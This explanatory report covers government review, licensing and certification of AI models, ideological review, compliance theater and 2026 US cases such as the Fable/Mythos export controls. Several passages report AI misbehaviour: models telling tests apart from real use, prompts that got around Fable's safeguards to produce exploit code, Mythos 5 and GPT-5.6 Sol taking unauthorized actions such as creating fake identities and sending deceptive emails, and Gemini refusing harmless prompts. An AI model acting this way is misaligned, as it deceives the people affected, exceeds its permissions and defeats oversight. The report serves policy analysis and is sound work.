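# Ideological Review of AI Models by Governments, and Compliance Theater in Safety Certification

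## What government review of AI models is and how it can fail

Governments review AI models when they test, register, certify or license them, directly or through others acting for them, and when public agencies set conditions for the models they buy. Most of this review is recent. China has required companies to file public-facing models with regulators since 2023, the United States tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and the European Union's AI Act includes an assessment requirement for high-risk uses. Some officials want to know whether a model could help an attacker break into computer networks, while others want to know whether it gives slanted answers about politics.

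Government review of an AI model can fail if the reviewer judges the model's political views instead of its dangers. It can also fail by producing certificates and reports that give little information about whether the model is safe.

### Models and evaluations

A language model is a program that generates text, and often computer code, from patterns it has learned in very large collections of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge. During post-training, they shape how it answers by training it further on chosen examples, or by having people judge its outputs and rewarding the preferred ones. This is mostly when developers train a model to refuse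 certain requests, or to give both sides of an argument about abortion.

The developer can also steer a finished model with a system prompt, which is plain-language instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. Rewriting a system prompt takes minutes and requires no new training. The product the public uses adds other parts to the model, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. ChatGPT, for instance, is a product built around GPT-5 and other models. A reviewer can get different results from testing the model alone and testing the whole product. Developers also keep updating both after release, so a result strictly applies only to the version tested.

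A model evaluation is a structured test in which assessors give a model questions or tasks and score its responses. Some evaluations measure capability. In one competition, for example, an AI agent (a model equipped to act on a computer with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Other evaluations measure whether safeguards hold when a user tries to get around them. Assessors often check political even-handedness with a paired-prompt test. They send the model matched requests from opposing sides, such as requests for essays praising each of two parties, and compare the answers.

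Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Some models' training data already contained the test questions. Models also now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected until after release.

### The forms of review, from weakest to strongest

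Voluntary testing binds the developer least. In the United States, this testing is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department center founded as the AI Safety Institute and since renamed again, as CAISSI. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. NIST, its parent institute, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The developer decides whether to take part and, formally, whether to release the model. The announcement mentions no penalty for a bad result, only "voluntary product improvements".

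Hatheway (2026) objected to that arrangement the same week in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, arguing that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a center that describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" is not independent of industry. Hatheway contrasted this with medicines, where companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. Drug companies run their own trials too, but they do not set the terms or rule on the results. The assessor, the person or body that decides whether a standard is met, need not do the testing.

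Purchasing conditions have more force, at least over companies that want government customers. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, directed federal agencies to require truth-seeking and ideological neutrality in their contracts for language models. The buying agency decides whether a model complies. If it finds a violation and the vendor refuses to correct it, the agency can terminate the contract, but the vendor may still sell the same model to everyone else.

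Under a registration rule, a company must enter its model in an official record before or soon after launch. The lightest rules only tell the state which models exist, but China's require more. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* describes a duty to file all public-facing models before launch, though the rules themselves apply it to services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilization. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a consultancy's guide, explains that companies that build, fine-tune or host their own model must complete a filing, which involves a security assessment, while those that only build on a model already filed need a simpler registration. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the filing system, and its local offices handle the registrations. By June 30, 2026, it had recorded 988 filings and 598 registrations, up from the 796 and 481 that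 Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* reports for the end of February. Regulators can take down an unfiled service, and app stores must check a service's compliance before listing it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide. A rule that bars a company from launching until it has filed is close to a licensing requirement.

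Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that a product or organization meets a standard. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, adds that the assessor should be independent and use criteria fixed in advance. A product that fails voluntary certification can still be sold, leaving buyers to decide whether the missing certificate matters, but one that fails mandatory certification cannot. The EU has made certification mandatory for high-risk AI systems. It has postponed the dates, but the assessment itself "remains mandatory", as SGS, a certification company, tells its customers in *EU AI Act Omnibus Update* (2026). Some of these systems must be assessed by an outside assessor, though providers may assess many of the others themselves.

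The outside assessors are not yet in place. The European Commission has acknowledged delays in designating them and a lack of agreed technical standards for them to apply. Team-NB, an association of European certifiers, expects that designation might not begin until early 2027. Oversight is even looser elsewhere. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, describes AI safety claims as resting entirely on tests that companies produce themselves or on outside firms they pick.

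Licensing is the strongest form of review because a developer may not release a model without official permission. NTIA treats it as certification made compulsory before release. In comments to NTIA, OpenAI supported licenses for future generations of the most capable models, and several safety groups wanted deep review before deployment because of catastrophic risks. Opponents expected a "regulatory moat" around large companies that can afford the process. One also warned that requiring permission could slow the correction of errors in products already on sale. This point is underrated, since delaying safety fixes would undermine the rule's purpose.

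In the United States the executive order of June 2, 2026, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, even though some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recalls. Members of Congress have proposed several versions of it anyway:

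- Senate bill S. 2938, in the text on congress.wiki, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without first meeting its disclosure duties, with fines of at least $1,000,000 a day.
- Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
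- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would reach back before release, to development itself. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes permits from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose secretary could move the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changes. In the sponsors' own summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, advanced development would pause until the new agency had its model review processes running, and violators would face up to 20 years in prison.

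### Ideological review

Ideological review is government assessment that rewards or penalizes a model for the political or moral views its answers express. The definition excludes a newspaper that scores chatbots for bias, because a newspaper is not a government. It also excludes an agency that measures political slant and publishes the figures without attaching a contract, license or legal threat, though a published score can become a penalty if public agencies start using it to decide what to buy.

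A state that punishes models for conservative answers is engaging in ideological review, as is one that punishes them for liberal answers. A state that requires neutrality is doing so too, since its officials must still decide which answers count as partisan. Whether such review is ever justified is a separate question. A government plausibly has better grounds for it when choosing a tool for its own clerks than when deciding what citizens may use.

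Several legitimate checks resemble ideological review. An accuracy check compares an answer with evidence that people of any politics can consult, such as the date of a law. The American purchasing conditions separate accuracy from neutrality, at least in their wording. Their truth-seeking condition covers factual accuracy and the admission of uncertainty, and Vought remarks that it will likely matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. By the definition above, the neutrality condition is ideological review, but the truth-seeking condition is not unless officials start to treat contested judgments as facts.

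A check for unlawful discrimination concerns how a system treats people, for instance whether a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants of one race more often than others. It can apply even to a system that expresses no opinions. Governments disagree about how far such checks should go. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the company xAI sued to challenge Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and that the Justice Department intervened in the case. A check for dangerous capability is easier to distinguish from ideological review, because a test of whether a model can find flaws in software gives the same result whatever the model would write about taxes.

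### Compliance theater

Compliance theater is activity that satisfies a safety requirement on paper without reducing the risk the requirement is meant to address. The phrase is common among people who manage corporate security and financial compliance. Security Boulevard's *The Hidden Cost of Compliance Theater* (2026) describes company boards that see a good audit score and assume the risk is under control, when the score may confirm only that staff completed a process. The International Compliance Association's *The theatre of compliance* traces the problem to the aftermath of scandals and data breaches, when the public wants a visible response and regulators respond with things they can measure, such as more policies, more documented training, and more regular assessments. Both pieces are practitioners' commentary with little data, but the mechanism is plausible. Sociologists have studied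 a similar problem called decoupling, which is a gap between an organization's formal procedures and what it does, or between what it does and the intended result.

Compliance theater differs from fraud, which requires a false statement, such as invented test results. A company can hold the required training session and record attendance accurately without changing anything about how its engineers work.

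Honest but weak testing is harder to distinguish from compliance theater, because it too can end in a false pass, a certificate given to something that does not meet the standard or is not safe. A test was a real attempt to find the risk, even if it missed, if it could have turned up a bad result and somebody would have acted on that result. An assessor who runs the best available evaluation without knowing that the model recognizes the test is testing honestly. If the assessor learns that the model recognizes the test and keeps issuing certificates because the rule requires only a score, the work has become theater. Whether testing is theater does not depend on intent, so people can perform it while sincerely believing that they are making something safer.

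### Three cases

A government can require AI models to refuse to help make weapons without enforcing a moral view, as long as its reviewers care only about what a user can get out of the model. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A refusal of this kind reflects a moral judgment by the developer, but the result would be the same if the model justified it in pacifist terms, in patriotic terms, or not at all. If reviewers began to mark down models for the opinions on arms control that accompany the refusal, that part of the review would be ideological.

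The same case can also produce compliance theater. Users can sometimes get around a refusal by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, so a reviewer who asks one blunt question, records the refusal and ends the review has learned almost nothing about the risk.

A model that declines to rank politicians is a harder case, as a real dispute shows. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. A nonprofit group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and some had put Donald Trump last. In the letter to Microsoft (Bailey, 2025), he invoked the state's consumer protection law and asked for all records on the training data, weighting or design behind the unfavorable ranking. He also suggested that the company might lose a legal immunity over such answers. Bailey's stated ground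 was accuracy, but there is no correct ranking of presidents to look up. The ranking depends on how much weight one gives to moving an embassy against everything else a president did or said. The newsletter Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* treated the letters as political pressure. That reading is right under the definition used here, because a state official assessed an answer for the judgment it expressed and threatened a penalty.

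The factual claims were also inconsistent. The letter to Microsoft includes its chatbot, Copilot, among three that ranked Trump last. The Missouri Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, also gives the number as three, but names ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. If only three chatbots ranked him last, the two documents cannot both be right.

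One of the six chatbots declined to answer. No review has taken place if its developer chose that policy freely. But if a government rewards the refusal, or punishes models that give a ranking, it is deciding which political judgments a model may express. That is ideological review even when the rule protects every politician equally, though it is a mild form that some people will think sensible for a chatbot in a government office.

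The last case is a safety document that nobody inside the company uses. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. If a law requires such a document and a company writes a good one, the engineers who decide on releases may still never open it. Security managers call such a policy shelfware. This is compliance theater, even if the document is well meant, because the company has met the requirement without reducing the risk. If the company tells regulators that it follows the document, that is fraud. If there were no requirement to meet, the document would just be publicity. Useful evidence that a company follows its document is a decision that the document changed, such as a postponed release or an extra round of tests. A document that insiders ignore may still reduce some risk if outsiders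 use it, for example by holding the company to its promises in court.

### Why the two failures belong together

The criteria for reviewing an AI model can be too loose or too mechanical. If a model must be "safe" or "neutral", reviewers have to decide what the word means, and their political preferences can influence that decision. Requiring a particular document or a minimum score leaves less room for politics but makes it easier to pass without being safe. Tightening the wording to prevent one failure may therefore make the other more likely, so the choice between fixed rules and reviewer discretion is an important part of designing a review.

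The American purchasing memorandum contains both kinds of criteria. Vendors' models must not manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas", but the memorandum gives agencies no test for identifying a dogma. Vendors must also give users a way to report violations, and a general email inbox meets this requirement.

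## How a voluntary safety review in the United States gained the power to hold back models

In May 2026 the US government could test an unreleased AI model only if its developer agreed. By the end of June, although Congress had passed no new law, it had forced one company to withdraw two models and then persuaded another to hold one back simply by asking. It forced the withdrawals using export controls, an existing power over the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners.

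### From testing agreements to the June order

In May 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, reached agreements with three developers, extending a practice that began with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. By then, the department had renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to match its secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The new agreements also let the center reassess models after release and do related research. They show no political motive and gave officials little power to abuse, since a company could decline to take part.

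In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it to the public. The company's internal tests had shown that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in software used throughout the economy. In response, some officials pushed for a stronger review in which models would need approval, as medicines do, according to *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. Infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the program should be then delayed the president's order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

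The order Trump signed on June 2 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark tests how well a model can attack computer systems and sets a threshold above which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting several other officials. Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model still in development would qualify, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. CAISI does not appear in the text the White House published. The lead agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, through CAISI's parent institute, NIST.

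The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models may "be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This limits what officials can do under that section, but they can still use other laws to the same effect, and a later clause preserves every power that departments already hold. The Commerce Department therefore did not break the order when it restricted two models ten days later. Another clause denies companies any right to enforce the order in court.

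On its face, the order has no political purpose, because its criterion is a model's ability to attack computers, which has nothing to do with the model's opinions. But it gives the NSA's director a great deal of discretion, because nobody outside the process can check whether the director applies the secret threshold evenly to friendly and unfriendly companies.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

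On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block apparent requests for help with hacking.

The US government had already tested Fable in the weeks before launch. Its testers, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

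At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department that barred every foreign national from using either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers that night. The directive gave no details of the security concern. Officials had told the company only verbally that they knew of a way around Fable's safeguards.

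The evidence was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. Their prompts had led Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the directive withheld only what an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this result. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but this is the company's summary of their opinion.

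The government backed down in stages. In a June 26 letter that Fortune (2026) described, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and allowed Mythos to go to "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

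As conditions for lifting the controls, Lutnick required Anthropic to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and supply computing power for their research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but ten days after the order made early access voluntary, officials had gained a way to make refusing it very expensive.

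*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes some observers who saw the directive as another blow in the fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had been going on since February. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". He also noted that the measure fitted its stated purpose badly, since it cut off the British while the same administration favored exporting advanced AI chips to China. Lutnick added to the doubts when he wrote on X that the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, without making clear what that meant. But there is also evidence that the directive was a safety decision. The conditions in Lutnick's letter concern only security, the Amazon report existed, the controls ended within three weeks, and officials soon restrained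 a second company that was not in a feud with the Pentagon.

The episode is therefore good evidence that the department had unchecked discretion, but only weak evidence that its motive was political. The department took a product away from its users without first giving written reasons, applying a published standard or offering a hearing. Anthropic itself wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

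### The request to OpenAI

On June 25, while Fable was still offline, news broke that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the matter said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards. In a conversation with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Lutnick wanted assurance that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

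OpenAI agreed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the next day the company opened the model to around 20 partners, with the government approving each customer, a stricter arrangement than OpenAI had anticipated. OpenAI described a looser procedure in which it shared names and officials gave feedback. In announcing the model, it objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not "become the long-term default".

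The restriction was not based on an agreed standard. The framework that Trump had ordered was not due until August. OpenAI rated Sol, the strongest version of the model, below its most dangerous category of cyber ability. In tests against Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had spent 700,000 hours of processor time attacking its own safeguards. Officials may have had good reasons to want further checks, but neither OpenAI's competitors nor the public could learn from the case what requirements a model must meet before release.

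CAISI did the additional testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told reporters that the administration had given the "green light", and GPT-5.6 went on general sale two days later. A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

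The official was legally correct, because no rule obliged OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just watched the government take a rival's best model off the market. Bove (2026), citing Politico, reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic then received an order, and OpenAI, the next company to receive a request, accepted it. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it had been showing the model to officials for a month and wanted their goodwill. An observer cannot tell consent from fear in such a case, which is why American courts look for implied threats when deciding whether officials coerced someone, as the Supreme Court did in *NRA v. Vullo*.

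Nothing known about the delay points to a political motive. No official has publicly complained about GPT-5.6's opinions or OpenAI's politics, and the concern about hacking matched the one officials had raised about Fable. Critics object to the method. Ball argued that the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules since Mythos, Roytburg and Nolan report. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had earlier called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime" assembled from existing legal powers. A company that believes officials have treated it worse than a competitor has no published criteria to cite and nobody to appeal to.

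### The unpublished framework

The framework might have answered these complaints, but the White House would not reveal what was in it or who had seen it. It announced in early August that it had finished the document by the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The June order makes the cyber benchmark and the threshold secret, but it does not classify the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes an official who defended withholding it, saying that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

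On August 4, White House staff went through the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, uninvited firms still did not know what it contained, and neither did allied governments wondering whether they could count as trusted partners.

The known details come from leaks collected in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). A model reportedly falls under the framework if its developer keeps its code closed, its abilities are state of the art, and it presents a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined the last two criteria. Companies should submit a version as close as possible to the one they intend to launch. Officials from several agencies then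 review it in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. The developer's employees would apparently have limited access to the model during those 30 days. This restriction could matter for safety because companies often use new models internally long before releasing them, and most oversight proposals have overlooked that period.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem to fall outside the framework altogether. This is an odd gap for a review concerned with hostile states, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers that worry Washington most, release their models in this form. American companies that publish open-weight models disagree about whether the omission helps them. They avoid a month of review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Those customers would be treating the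 review as a certification, although it certifies nothing and they would not know what the reviewers had tested.

In August the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. On September 1 it sued the two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury to enforce the request. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's position that advanced models should undergo rigorous testing, but that an administration that has already retaliated against an AI company cannot expect the public to assume it is acting in good faith.

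The government responded quickly with 132 pages from the Office of Science and Technology Policy, nearly all of them redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel expected the two sides to agree soon on a schedule for releasing more.

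With this much redacted, outsiders could not tell if officials approved one company's model quickly and delayed another's because they disliked its owner. The redactions do not show that the framework contains anything political. Agencies often withhold drafts and internal advice, and the missing passages may include companies' trade secrets.

### The security case and its critics

Supporters of review can cite more than the government's word that the danger is real. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and "all but the most skilled human security experts". Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote on X that a firm that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it. John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA, compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. His comparison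 was rhetoric, but there is also test evidence. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity evaluations of models with their safeguards switched off and internet access switched on. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails to software maintainers. The institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviors rather than 19 separate incidents, but could not fully explain them.

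The argument for the review also rests on speed. A model can reach hundreds of millions of people in days, and a rule that takes a year to write will not help if attackers find a serious jailbreak before officials do. A short review before release, by people with security clearances who know which systems are vulnerable, is a modest request by comparison.

There are also decent reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Developers can train a model on published test questions, deliberately or not, and attackers could learn what to try from a published list of dangerous tasks. Neither reason applies to the procedure, so officials could publish how long a review lasts, who decides, what counts as a trusted partner and how a company can object.

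Lyons, writing for AEI in May before Trump had signed anything, criticized a mandatory system. Lyons argues that a drug's risks can be bounded and measured because its chemical properties are fixed, whereas a language model responds to a nearly endless range of inputs in ways that even its developer cannot predict. Certifying such a system as safe would give "at most a false sense of security". Lyons shares the common worry that approval costs favor established companies, and prefers to rely on developers' own caution, followed by lawsuits when they cause harm. The unpredictability of models is a good reason not to certify one as safe in general. It is a weaker objection to a narrow test, since it is useful to know that a model can break into a bank's network even if nobody can list everything else it might do. Lyons also praises Anthropic for holding Mythos back without being told to. That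 worked in April, but a company under pressure from competitors may not make the same choice every time.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the government's actions after the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6. It opposes drug-style approval for AI, yet finds the present arrangement "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". A formal regulator must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, publish its reasoning and hear appeals, and Congress defines its powers. Under the White House's arrangement, officials need only pick a legal tool and apply it. Cato expects them to use it against companies they dislike, and thinks they will be more tempted when the product can create speech.

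The Fable case is evidence that passing the voluntary review gave a company no protection. Anthropic had submitted to testing before it released Fable, and officials acted anyway. Cato concludes from the case that companies that refuse testing will probably face retaliation, but this goes further than the record, because Anthropic had not refused.

Critics who want more regulation took a position close to Cato's on secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies it governs cannot work. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one of the bills that would put the review into law, wants a civilian agency to run it in the open. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.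 Because these critics disagree about how much review there should be, their shared objection to secrecy is probably not just a cover for their views on regulation.

### Who controls the reviewer

CAISI is small for the work it does, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was dismissed from the post after four days. The government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before, which makes the dismissal look suspicious, but the timing alone does not establish a motive. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months and that NIST's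 director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

The center had meanwhile stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. If an official ordered the halt, somebody wanted to keep the findings from the public. More funding could fix the problem if a depleted staff was busy with urgent tests on GPT-5.6 and its successors. Either way, the public lost its only direct way to see the center's work just as that work began to affect which models people could use.

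The center's independence weakened further in the autumn, after it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick had invited Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier. On November 8, the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

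Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If the reports are right, the officials who want a model delayed now supervise the people who test whether the delay is necessary. Those testers would know which result their supervisors wanted without being told. The pressure could also favor industry, and some critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House would soften findings to please technology companies. Others saw an advantage in the move because a center close to the president might have more influence and receive more money. There is no public evidence so far that anyone has altered a finding in either direction, so this is a case of unchecked discretion rather than political motive.

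The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, replying instead with a general statement that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. In September Trump had asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. A House committee had advanced a bill in June to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). As of the latest public reporting before December 2026, the center still had only an acting director.

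### The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

Only one act in this history has strong evidence of a political motive, and it came before the June order and was unrelated to any safety test. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept a contract term allowing it to use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to sign unless the contract excluded autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. The armed forces had to stop using its models, and defense contractors could no longer use them in government work.

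Like any buyer, the Pentagon was entitled to reject terms it did not like and sign with another supplier, but the designation went further by restricting what other companies could buy. Kahn reports that by then David Sacks, who led the White House's AI policy, had accused Anthropic of being "woke" and "leftist" and of using fear to capture its regulators. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, had also publicly attacked the company, according to Kahn. These remarks show hostility but do not prove that it caused the designation, particularly since Sacks worked at the White House and the Pentagon made the decision.

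Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the government had designated it under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one of the designations was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The ruling is much better evidence of the government's motive than an insult on social media, because a judge reached it after hearing the government's side.

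On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The argument has some merit. A military that depends on a model has reason to worry if the supplier could change how it behaves, and a supplier that has already refused certain uses may seem more likely to do so. But every developer of a closed model has the same ability, so the argument does not explain well why the Pentagon singled out the one that had turned down its terms. It is also hard to reconcile with the government's later decision, in late June, to approve the release of Mythos 5, Anthropic's most dangerous model, to a group that included federal agencies.

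The two rulings concern separate designations under separate laws, so neither cancels the other. Anthropic has a judgment that the government punished it for its speech, but it remains a designated risk. On October 13 the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

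On the California court's view, officials used the designation to penalize Anthropic for its stance on how customers may use its models. Even on that view, the designation was not ideological review in the strict sense, because there is no sign that officials examined the models' answers. But the charge that Anthropic is "woke" resembles the complaint behind the Unbiased AI Principles, which do require agencies to judge models' answers.

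## The United States rule against ideological bias in models the government buys

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order about the language models that federal agencies buy. Agency heads may buy only models developed according to the order's two Unbiased AI Principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order acknowledges that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market.

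### What prompted the order

The order gives three examples of bias. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied with the same request for people of other races. In the third, a model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

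The order doesn't name a company, but the pictures of popes and Vikings match those from Google's Gemini, whose image generator caused a scandal in February 2024. Some users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms. Google soon stopped the tool from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge, wrote in a company blog post that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce the same type of person. Its engineers had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless prompts.

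The episode supports part of the order's argument. Google had made a deliberate choice about race that users could not see, and some of the resulting pictures were historically false. But the episode was also an engineering mistake, which Google corrected without any government rule. Image generators did most to prompt the order's requirements, yet the order covers only language models. Vought's memorandum on how to apply it lets agencies decide whether to extend the requirements to image generators.

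### The wording of the two principles

The truth-seeking principle requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

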